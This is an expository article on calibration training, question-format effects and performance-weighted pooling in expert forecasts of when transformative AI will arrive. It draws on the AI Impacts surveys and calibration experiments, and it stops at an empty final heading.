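# Calibration training and performance-weighted pooling in expert forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

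## What is being forecast, and what structured elicitation adds

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for drawing probabilities from experts and combining them into one forecast. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace it to nuclear safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt at a standard method in 1975 and found that its experts disagreed widely. Analysts then had to work out how to check and combine the experts' probabilities. They have since used such methods in volcanology, public health, ecology and investment banking. A newer use is forecasting the year in which AI first reaches a defined level, such as transformative AI, whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

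Governments drawing up contingency plans, investors and heads of AI laboratories all act on some view of when transformative AI will arrive, stated or not. They cannot check that view against a record, because no event has yet been generally accepted as its arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. (Language models drafted most of that RAND report; its human authors directed and checked the text.) Some forecasters project the growth of computing power instead of polling experts, but they still rely on opinion to choose how much computing power would be enough, usually from an estimate of the human brain's capacity.

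It is unclear whether expert opinion can do this job. Colson and Cooke describe the ideal target as a quantity that scientists could measure in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans, where experts can reason from measurements on other organisms. An arrival date partly fits that description, because people will be able to observe it, though too late to plan for it, and today's test results give some related evidence. But Colson and Cooke also warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, and the arrival of advanced AI depends on what investors, firms and governments choose to do. A record of scored forecasts could establish whether AI researchers have the relevant skill, which their titles and publications do not.

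### A date as a distribution

An expert who answers only "2040" leaves out most of what a planner needs. A fuller answer gives a probability for each of several years, such as a 10% chance that transformative AI has arrived by the end of 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. These probabilities are cumulative, so the expert is assigning 40% to the years 2031 to 2040, 40% to 2041 to 2080, and 10% to some time after 2080 or never. Another expert might have the same median, 2040, but give 10% by 2038 and 90% by 2043. A headline would report both forecasts as "2040", although the first reaches a 10% chance of arrival eight years earlier than the second.

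To get a probability for every year, an analyst has to fit a curve to the stated points. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts, fitted a gamma distribution to three pairs of year and probability from each respondent. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually misses at least one of the three points slightly. It also approaches 100% over time, so it assigns no probability to the event never happening. In Cooke's method, experts more often give the values at fixed probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%. The range between the outer two values should contain the truth nine times in ten.

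### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% probability happen. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and sharper forecasts have probabilities closer to 0 or 100%, or narrower ranges of years. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. An expert's distribution over arrival dates can therefore be checked for sharpness now but not for calibration, and a single outcome would barely help. Arrival in 2029 would not refute an expert who had given 10% by 2030, since one in ten such forecasts should come true.

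A forecaster can be calibrated or sharp without being both. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her colleague gives either a 100% or a 0% chance of rain each day and is right on seven days out of ten. His forecasts are as sharp as possible but poorly calibrated, because the outcomes he calls certain fail to happen three times in ten.

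Gneiting and colleagues build the same contrast into a simulation. Each day the simulation draws a signal μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is μ plus noise with variance 1. A forecaster who sees the signal issues a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. A "climatological" forecaster ignores it and issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, every day. Both forecasters' 90% ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time, but the informed forecaster's are about 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's about 4.7. They therefore recommend the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

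The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. For an event that either happens or does not, take the probability given to each of the two outcomes, subtract 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the one that did not, square both differences and add them. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. (Many later writers count only one of the two squares, which halves every score.)

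The expert who gave 10% by 2030 scores (0.1 − 0)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.02 if 2030 ends without the event, and (0.1 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)² = 1.62 if the event has happened by then.

Under this rule, an expert gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is p but states q, her expected score is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on what she states, and it is zero when q equals p. If she believes the probability is 10%, her expected score is 0.18 if she reports 10%, 0.20 if she reports 0% and 0.50 if she reports 50%.

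Over the ten days, the constant 30% forecast has an average score of 0.42 and the forecasts of certainty average 0.60. In Brier's worked example, which also has three wet days in ten, a set of actual forecasts that varied with the weather averaged 0.19. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that a score can be computed from one forecast but is a reliable guide to accuracy only over many.

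### The procedure, step by step

Hanea and colleagues call a procedure "structured" only if it asks questions with a clear operational meaning, follows open and repeatable rules, guards against known biases, documents everything and allows a check against data. In practice, the organisers follow six steps.

Structured elicitation starts by defining the event. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues say each question should specify details such as the time, the place, the unit and the method of measurement. "When will AI reach human level?" specifies almost none of these. It doesn't establish which tasks matter, which humans AI is compared with, how much it can cost to run, or whether a laboratory prototype would count.

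Then they choose experts. Hemming and colleagues recommend a diverse group, because earlier work in conservation found that nobody could tell in advance which experts would be reliable. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical influences on progress.

The third step is training, in which the experts practise stating probabilities on questions with known answers. They usually get feedback, so that someone whose "90% certain" ranges contain the truth only half the time can notice and widen them.

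Next, the organisers elicit a forecast from each expert in private. Hemming and colleagues ask for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the two bounds. This order makes experts consider the extremes before they can anchor on a favourite number. As Hemming and colleagues acknowledge, the format does not specify whether the best guess is a mean, median or mode, and on its own it yields an interval rather than a full distribution. These are drawbacks when forecasting arrival dates. Organisers can ask for fixed percentiles instead, but many experts find those hard to give, particularly when nobody is in the room to help.

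The experts also answer seed questions, and the organisers score their answers. The organisers already know the answer to a seed question, or will learn it before the study ends, but the experts don't know it when they respond. Colson and Cooke insist that seed questions come from the experts' own field, which rules out general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice. For an AI panel, a suitable question might be what score the best system will reach on a named test six months from now.

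Finally, the organisers combine the forecasts, either by having the experts reach a consensus through discussion or by applying a mathematical rule. The rule may weight all experts equally or give more weight to those who did better on the seed questions, as Roger Cooke's classical model does.

Like structured elicitation, a survey of machine learning researchers can define the event carefully and collect a distribution from every respondent. But it leaves out the calibration training and seed questions, so it provides no measured basis for trusting one respondent more than another.

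Two well-known protocols have experts communicate between rounds of estimates. In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a facilitator's summary of the group's answers, and answer again. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts give private estimates, hold an open, facilitated discussion, and then give private estimates again. An analyst combines the second-round estimates without asking for consensus.

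Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011, with 150 participants and 155 questions over four years. Most participants' Brier scores improved after the discussion. But no comparison group answered twice without discussion, so some or all of the gain may have come from considering the question a second time.

The second round can fail if experts do not record their revised answers. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe an OECD project that asked computer scientists whether current AI could pass tests written for humans. After a first round of ratings, the experts met online for three hours. Many explained how they would now change their answers, but they did not go back to the questionnaire to change them. The organisers had to supplement the recorded ratings with remarks from the meeting, which are much harder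 to score than revised probabilities.

### Which event the date belongs to

The first step, defining the event, causes the most trouble in AI forecasting, because the same few labels cover many different thresholds.

| Label | What has to be true | Does it require use in the economy? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), "every task" version | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
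| HLMI, "most professions" version | Machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | No |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), economic version | Systems can do most economically valuable work at or above human level | No |
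| AGI, cognitive version | AI can perform all cognitive tasks at human level | No |
| Transformative AI | AI causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Yes |

The "every task" version of HLMI comes from the first AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace and colleagues kept it, adding that respondents should ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and should "think feasibility, not adoption". The "most professions" version comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reused it. This version is much easier to satisfy, because a machine that matched the typical accountant, driver and nurse could meet it even if it could not match the best surgeons and mathematicians.

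Full automation of labour looks almost the same as the "every task" version of HLMI, and Grace and colleagues argue that reaching HLMI would either imply full automation or come close. However, the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the full automation question does not. Someone who fears a war or a collapse in research funding could therefore consistently give a later date for full automation than for HLMI.

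AGI has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues mainly use the economic definition in the table, while *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) uses the cognitive one. The cognitive definition does not require robots, because "all cognitive tasks" excludes physical work such as plumbing and fruit-picking, which "every task" includes.

Unlike the other entries, transformative AI is defined by its effects. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, organisations put it to use, and society measurably changes. The stages can be far apart. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, although software spreads much faster than wiring. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

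Specialists also confuse these events. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, a condition the survey question explicitly excludes. They also use the "every task" definition of HLMI in their summary but the "most professions" definition in their chapter on definitions.

Two dates therefore show whether forecasters agree only if they refer to the same event, at the same stage and under the same assumptions. When one event cannot happen without another, logic determines their order but not how far apart they are. Machines that do every task better than people can also carry out most professions, so a consistent forecaster never gives "every task" a higher probability by any year than "most professions". She might put her median for "most professions" at 2035 and for "every task" at 2050, and the fifteen years between them would be her estimate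 of how long the remaining tasks will take. The same problem arises within a single panel if half the experts take AGI to include physical work and half do not. The average of their distributions then describes neither event, and giving the better forecasters more weight does not fix this.

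## How surveys of machine learning researchers arrive at a date

Researchers have run surveys on the arrival of human-level AI for half a century. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19, the earliest from 1972. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions each time.

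### Who takes part

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a 15% response rate. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about the dangers of AI would have no special reason to accept. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50, sent repeated reminders, and tested its questions by asking people to explain aloud how they understood them.

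The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, and AI Impacts puts most questions to random subsets of respondents so that it can cover more topics. Of the 2,778 participants in 2023, 1,714 gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for full automation of labour. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three pairs of year and probability, then averaged the curves.

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" has no seed questions (questions with known answers, used to score forecasters) to base weights on, so it counts every respondent's probability curve equally. The closest substitute is its set of 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. Many of those forecasts will eventually be checkable, but each respondent dates only four milestones, which is too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

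### Two formats for the same question

AI Impacts collects the three pairs of years and probabilities in one of two formats. In the "fixed-probabilities" format, it asks in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. In the "fixed-years" format, it asks how likely HLMI is to arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. It randomly assigns half the respondents to each format, and each person keeps the same format throughout.

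Grace and colleagues found that forecasts of HLMI differ greatly depending on the question format. The format should make no difference to someone who already has a distribution in mind. If she gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, she will answer "20 years" when asked about 50% and "50%" when asked about 20 years. But in 2023, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years (2040) among people who were given probabilities and asked for years, and after 34 years (2057) among people who were given years and asked for probabilities. The fixed-years format had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues found in a 2019 survey that respondents given fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter.

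Because respondents were randomly assigned a format, the two groups should hold much the same opinions, and a gap this large almost certainly comes from the format. Perhaps people without a settled view take cues from the numbers they are shown. A list of years that runs to 50 might push the date later, and a list of probabilities that runs to 90% might push it earlier.

The published date of 2047 pools answers to both question formats and depends on the even split between them. If AI Impacts had used only fixed probabilities, the published date for the same population would have been about 2040. Surveying more people would not remove this effect of the format, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

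The 17-year format effect is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The drop is probably still real, because both surveys mixed the two formats. Even the longer of the two waits in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' opinion has changed than of what date they expect.

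The organisers of a structured panel also have to choose a question format, but they could ask some seed questions in each format and check which format produced more accurate answers. AI Impacts cannot make that check on the HLMI question until HLMI arrives, so its data give no reason to prefer 2040 to 2057.

### The dates so far

The table gives the year in which each survey's combined forecast reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to use judgement in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves.

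| When AI Impacts ran the survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts at first reported 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, and some accounts still use that number. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the 2024 survey. The two dates in the bottom row come from a Hungarian news report on it, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

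AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, 21 months after it collected the answers. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey. Delays like this matter because opinion in the field can shift by a decade in little more than a year.

The HLMI date changed little between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about fifteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Over the whole series, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. Grace and colleagues tested the shift between 2022 and 2023 among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and found it too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0001). The early end of the forecast moved less. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. For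 full automation of labour, the 2023 forecast did not reach 10% until 2037.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than the HLMI date. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the forecast dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Some of this difference is to be expected, because respondents thought AI would be able to do most of these tasks within ten years, and those dates could not move 13 years earlier as the HLMI date did. But the difference also suggests that the events of 2023 changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their expectations about particular abilities.

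### Tasks and occupations

The two main questions are worded so similarly that their answers should be close to the same date. The HLMI question asks about "every task" and the full automation question asks about "all occupations". Otherwise, they set the same standard. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one large task, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, or only slightly later.

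In 2023 respondents put the automation of all occupations 69 years later than the automation of all tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it. They argue that if the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, like the difference between asking about fixed years and asking about fixed probabilities. But respondents may think tasks and occupations are less closely connected than the definitions imply.

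Besides the assumption of undisturbed science, which only the HLMI question includes, Grace and colleagues point to the order of the questions. Before people answered about full automation, AI Impacts asked them when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 survey are still unsure why the gap is so large.

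The assumption about science probably explains only part of the gap. Suppose respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2116 if science continues undisturbed. To lower the chance of full automation by 2116 to 50%, they would have to think that a major disruption was at least 44% likely and that it would prevent machines from replacing all workers by then. Some respondents may be that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the average respondent is.

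AI Impacts put the questions to different random subsets of researchers, so the gap does not prove that any individual held contradictory views. But it does show that the same population will give dates about seventy years apart for nearly the same event. If most researchers already had a distribution over arrival dates in mind, such a small change in wording should not have had such a large effect. Many of them probably formed their answers on the spot, from whatever came to mind as they read the questions.

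In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked respondents how much of the progress to human-level performance their own area had made since they started working in it, then projected that pace forwards to get a date. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. Each projection covers only one area of AI, and machines cannot do every task until the slowest area has caught up. The median area should therefore reach human level well before HLMI, so although 19 years is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation, it is compatible with a much later date than 2047. The projection also assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents reported faster progress in the second half of their careers than in the first.

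Headlines usually give only the HLMI date, the earlier of the two. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an early summary of that year's results, acknowledges that leaving out the answers on full automation biased the figure. A reader who has seen only "2047" doesn't know that another group of researchers answered a nearly equivalent question with 2116 in the same month.

### Asking the same people again

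A change between one AI Impacts survey and the next could mean that researchers changed their minds, or that different researchers answered. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey in 2019. They received 84 replies and matched 49 of them to a 2016 answer in the same format. They also kept the 2016 definition of HLMI.

In 2016 these 49 people had together given HLMI a 50% chance by 2062, a wait of 46 years. In 2019 their combined date was 2076, a wait of about 57 years. Zhang and colleagues found that the change was not statistically significant, so it may be noise, and the people who answered a second time may not be typical. The result therefore does not establish that researchers became more sceptical, nor does it support the idea that individual researchers hold steady views about the date.

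Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences and got 524 responses, 296 of them usable. Most of the excluded respondents had skipped the forecasting questions. Twelve had given cumulative probabilities that did not rise over time, an error that a few minutes of practice might have caught.

The fresh sample gave a 50% chance by 2060. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method, got 2058, and took the two results as a sign that opinion was stable. But they had asked the fresh sample about an easier milestone: when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. HLMI in the 2016 sense covers every task, so it should come later. If researchers in 2019 expected the easier milestone at about the time that researchers in 2016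 had expected the harder one, opinion on the harder one had probably moved later, as it did among the 49. Otherwise, respondents paid little attention to the difference in wording. Neither possibility fits well with forecasts that are both stable and coherent.

Forecasts for some nearer milestones, by contrast, had moved earlier. In 2016 researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they moved that date to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language processing may explain the change. A researcher can expect bestsellers sooner and HLMI later without contradiction, since HLMI also requires machines to do everything else. Progress in one ability may therefore be a poor guide to when the same researchers will expect HLMI.

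### Who does not answer

Response rates have fallen from about 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts argues that such rates are normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict about 10% for an invitation list of more than 20,000 people. The sample can still be biased if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

Critics have mostly worried that the surveys include too many people who fear AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts has a fairly strong reply. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median probability of human extinction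 or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole sample. But these checks concern the risk questions, so they don't establish that the sample is representative in its forecasts of when AI will reach a given level.

The evidence on whether nonresponse biases the date comes from comparing groups. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, and they expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make the date slightly earlier. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they make up about a tenth of the field, so they were about 7% of respondents instead of about 10%. Even if women's dates differed from men's by 20 years, this would shift a simple average by less than a year. Biases of this kind are small compared with the effect of the question format.

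A more serious gap is the shortage of people from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 survey think these researchers are under-represented because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Similarly, respondents to Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had a weaker citation record. Staff at the leading companies see systems months before outsiders do, which should help them with near-term forecasts, but many also have money and careers that depend on rapid progress. Including more of them would probably change the forecast, but it is unclear whether it would make the forecast more accurate.

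### What the surveys do well

With thousands of respondents, AI Impacts can try several versions of a question and measure the effect of each. A panel of 20 experts could not do this reliably. Its organisers would normally choose one format and publish one date, without learning that another format might have moved it by 17 years. Some of the inconsistency in the AI Impacts results is visible only because AI Impacts tested for it. Repeating the questions also showed that the date hardly changed for six years and then fell after 2022.

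The benefit of domain knowledge is harder to demonstrate. AI researchers know which problems have resisted solution, which ought to help them judge what machines will do next. But in the 2019 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who took it in North America, and AI Impacts found a difference in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If technical knowledge determined the answers, where someone took their first degree should not matter so much. Without scored questions, there is no way to tell which group's forecasts are more accurate.

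A large sample can also give a false impression of precision. The confidence band around the combined HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample, not closer agreement among respondents. The band shows how precisely AI Impacts measured the average opinion of the researchers it reached, and the truth could lie well outside it.

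AI Impacts describes experts' predictions as "inconsistent and unreliable", and reasons that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average because their predictions differ so widely. It adds that the group's combined forecast might still be good. Averaging can produce a forecast better than most of the individual ones if some people err early and others late, but it cannot remove an error that most respondents share. The effect of the question format shows that a questionnaire can shift a whole sample's answers in the same direction.

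## Calibration training and its measured effect

Averaging experts' forecasts cannot remove an error that most of the experts share. Psychologists have known of one such error, overconfidence, for half a century. When people say they are 90% sure, they are usually right less than 90% of the time. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, describe overconfidence as one of two robust findings about stated probabilities. The other is that people adjust their confidence too little when questions get harder or easier. Calibration training aims to correct such errors, above all overconfidence, before a panel's organisers combine the forecasts.

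### A training session

The trainee answers a batch of questions whose answers the instructor knows. Some are true-or-false statements, such as "Mars is farther from Earth than Venus is," and the trainee gives her confidence in each answer, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Others ask for a number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, and the trainee gives a range she is 90% sure contains it. The instructor then reveals the answers and compares the trainee's confidence with how often she was right. The trainee adjusts her confidence and tries another batch.

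Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course of this kind. The course takes three to four hours online, contains a hundred questions in each format, and teaches two ways of checking an answer. In the "equivalent bet" test, trainees choose between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Someone who would rather spin the wheel is less confident than she claimed. In a "premortem", trainees assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and revise it.

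Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, and only six contain the true value. A calibrated expert's ranges would contain about nine. If the questions are unrelated, a calibrated expert would get six or fewer only about 1.3% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The feedback is therefore to widen her ranges. If her errors follow a bell curve around her best guess, a range that contains 60% of answers extends 0.84 standard deviations to either side, and one that contains 90% extends 1.64, so her ranges need to be nearly twice as wide. For example, if she put a city's population between 2.5 and 3.5 million, she should have said about 2 to 4 million.

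With only ten questions, even a calibrated expert's ranges will contain eight or fewer of the true values about a quarter of the time, so a score of eight would be weak grounds for changing anything. The direction of the misses also matters. If all four of the true values she missed lay above her ranges, she should shift her ranges up as well as widen them.

Doubling a range is harder when the quantity is an arrival date. An expert who gave 2030 to 2050 for transformative AI, and doubled the range around its midpoint, would get 2020 to 2060, which starts in the past. The early end can move only a few years, so she has to add most of the extra width at the late end. She can't tell from her results on city populations how far to extend it.

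### Feedback and instruction

Psychologists use "outcome feedback" to mean telling people only the correct answers. People can learn little about their calibration from a single answer. "Performance feedback" compares their confidence with their accuracy over many answers, or scores each answer with a scoring rule. An expert who learns that she was 90% sure of forty answers but got only 28 right can see that she was overconfident and by how much.

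Instruction in reasoning is meant to improve the forecast itself. Trainees learn to start from a base rate (how often similar events have happened), to average several independent estimates, and to revise a forecast in proportion to the strength of new evidence. A related technique changes the task instead of teaching a rule. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had people list reasons for and against each answer before choosing one, because they suspected people mostly look for evidence supporting the answer they have picked. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff describe this as moderately successful at reducing overconfidence, but Kelly and Mandel note that similar techniques have since received little support.

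Most courses mix several of these elements, so it is hard to tell which ones worked. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes earlier calibration training as mostly programmes that combine expert instruction with personal feedback, including Kelly and Mandel's course and a 2023 study by Stone and colleagues.

### What the experiments found

Two classic experiments, reported by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) in *Training for calibration*, gave a lot of performance feedback to just 24 people. The first group completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each. According to Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, trainees received a graph of their calibration and several scores after each session, and discussed them with the experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement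 came after the first round of feedback. The second experiment, with only three sessions, showed the same pattern. About a third of all the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before they started.

The best evidence that training can improve real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in the same US intelligence tournament where Hanea and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to a reasoning module that took less than an hour. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Over four years, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than untrained ones, according to the paper's summary, though its yearly results include a 12% gain in the second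 year. The difference was about 0.3 to 0.6 of the standard deviation among forecasters, and it lasted to the end of each nine-month season.

Random assignment makes it likely that the training caused the gain. However, Chang and colleagues counted only people who had forecast more than 30 questions in a year (213 to 399 people, depending on the year), which could bias the comparison if training affected who kept forecasting. It is also unclear which part of the training helped. In the first year, a group taught to challenge their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases improved as much as a group taught about probability. In the fourth year, trained forecasters labelled the reasoning behind their forecasts, and those who reported using base rates tended to be more accurate. This is only a correlation, but the political science lessons showed no such correlation.

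In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. After matching students with similar characteristics, they found that the app's more challenging training, which took under 30 minutes, reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The effect was small, so they call the result a proof of concept.

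Two larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people, found no effect (Martin and Mandel 2025, *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*). Participants chose which of two cities had the larger population and stated how confident they were. One group learned after each question whether they were right. Another group also received a score for each answer, based on a rule designed to be easy to understand, and a report on their overconfidence or underconfidence after each block of questions. Neither group's calibration improved. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were better calibrated, but they did not improve more than others.

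*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports a preregistered experiment that used an AI system's probabilities to teach calibration. In it, 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in photographs were cancerous. They judged 100 cells with the right answer shown after each one, then 100 with a prediction from an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, and finally 180 with no help. A third saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy warranted. Another third saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, most of them close to 0 or 100%. The rest saw only whether it classified each cell as cancerous.

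Only people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. They remained overconfident, but less so. According to the fitted curve, cells to which they gave a 90% chance of being cancerous were cancerous about two times in three at the start and three times in four at the end. The other two groups' calibration error hardly changed, although everyone had been given a hundred right answers at the start. The participants who improved seem to have picked up the general level of caution in the displayed probabilities, so probabilities that were badly calibrated for the classifier improved people's calibration more than accurate ones did.

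### Why the results differ

The best clue comes from Kelly and Mandel, who tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after the commercial course. The questions were about city populations and asked for either a 90% range or a choice between two cities. On the ranges, the analysts began overconfident, and their calibration error fell by about one standard deviation (d = 1.05), a large effect. The reported averages imply that fewer than eight in ten ranges contained the true value even after the course. On the choices, the analysts began underconfident and became more so. An analyst's improvement on one format had no detectable relation to improvement on the other.

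The study had no control group, so practice may explain some of the improvement on ranges. But the opposite results on the two formats support Kelly and Mandel's conclusion that the course mainly made analysts less confident, without making them better at telling when confidence was justified. Training with that effect improves calibration in people who start out overconfident but worsens it in those who don't.

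Whether people start out overconfident depends partly on how hard the questions are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that untrained people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, with the crossover at about 80% correct. Kelly and Mandel's analysts got 80% of the city pairs right before training, so their lack of overconfidence is not surprising. Martin and Mandel also used city pairs, and if their participants found them similarly easy, feedback had little overconfidence to correct. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees got only 67% right in their last round of training, and overconfidence is common on questions that hard.

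How much personal attention trainees get may matter too. Martin and Mandel point out that successful methods have usually involved intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues got their improvement without a facilitator, but it was small.

People can also overcorrect without training. In their follow-up study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 general-knowledge questions to 12 untrained people, 15 of their former trainees and eight researchers who had studied calibration, themselves included. The untrained people's average confidence was 5.7 percentage points above their accuracy, while the researchers' was 6.8 points below theirs. The researchers had apparently overcorrected because they knew that people tend to be overconfident, and their calibration was no better than the untrained group's. The former trainees did best, with about half the calibration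 error of the untrained people. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that this may have been luck, because the test was about as difficult as the questions the trainees had practised on.

The organisers of an AI panel should therefore find out whether their experts are overconfident or underconfident before training them. Overconfidence is common, but Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that found the analysts underconfident.

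The choice matters for planners because an expert who becomes less confident about the arrival date assigns a higher probability to both early and late arrival. Suppose an expert gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 50% chance by 2040. If she keeps the median and doubles the spread of a symmetrical curve, her probability for 2034 rises to about 20%. If she was already calibrated, the training has quadrupled her estimate of early arrival without justification.

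### Calibration without discrimination

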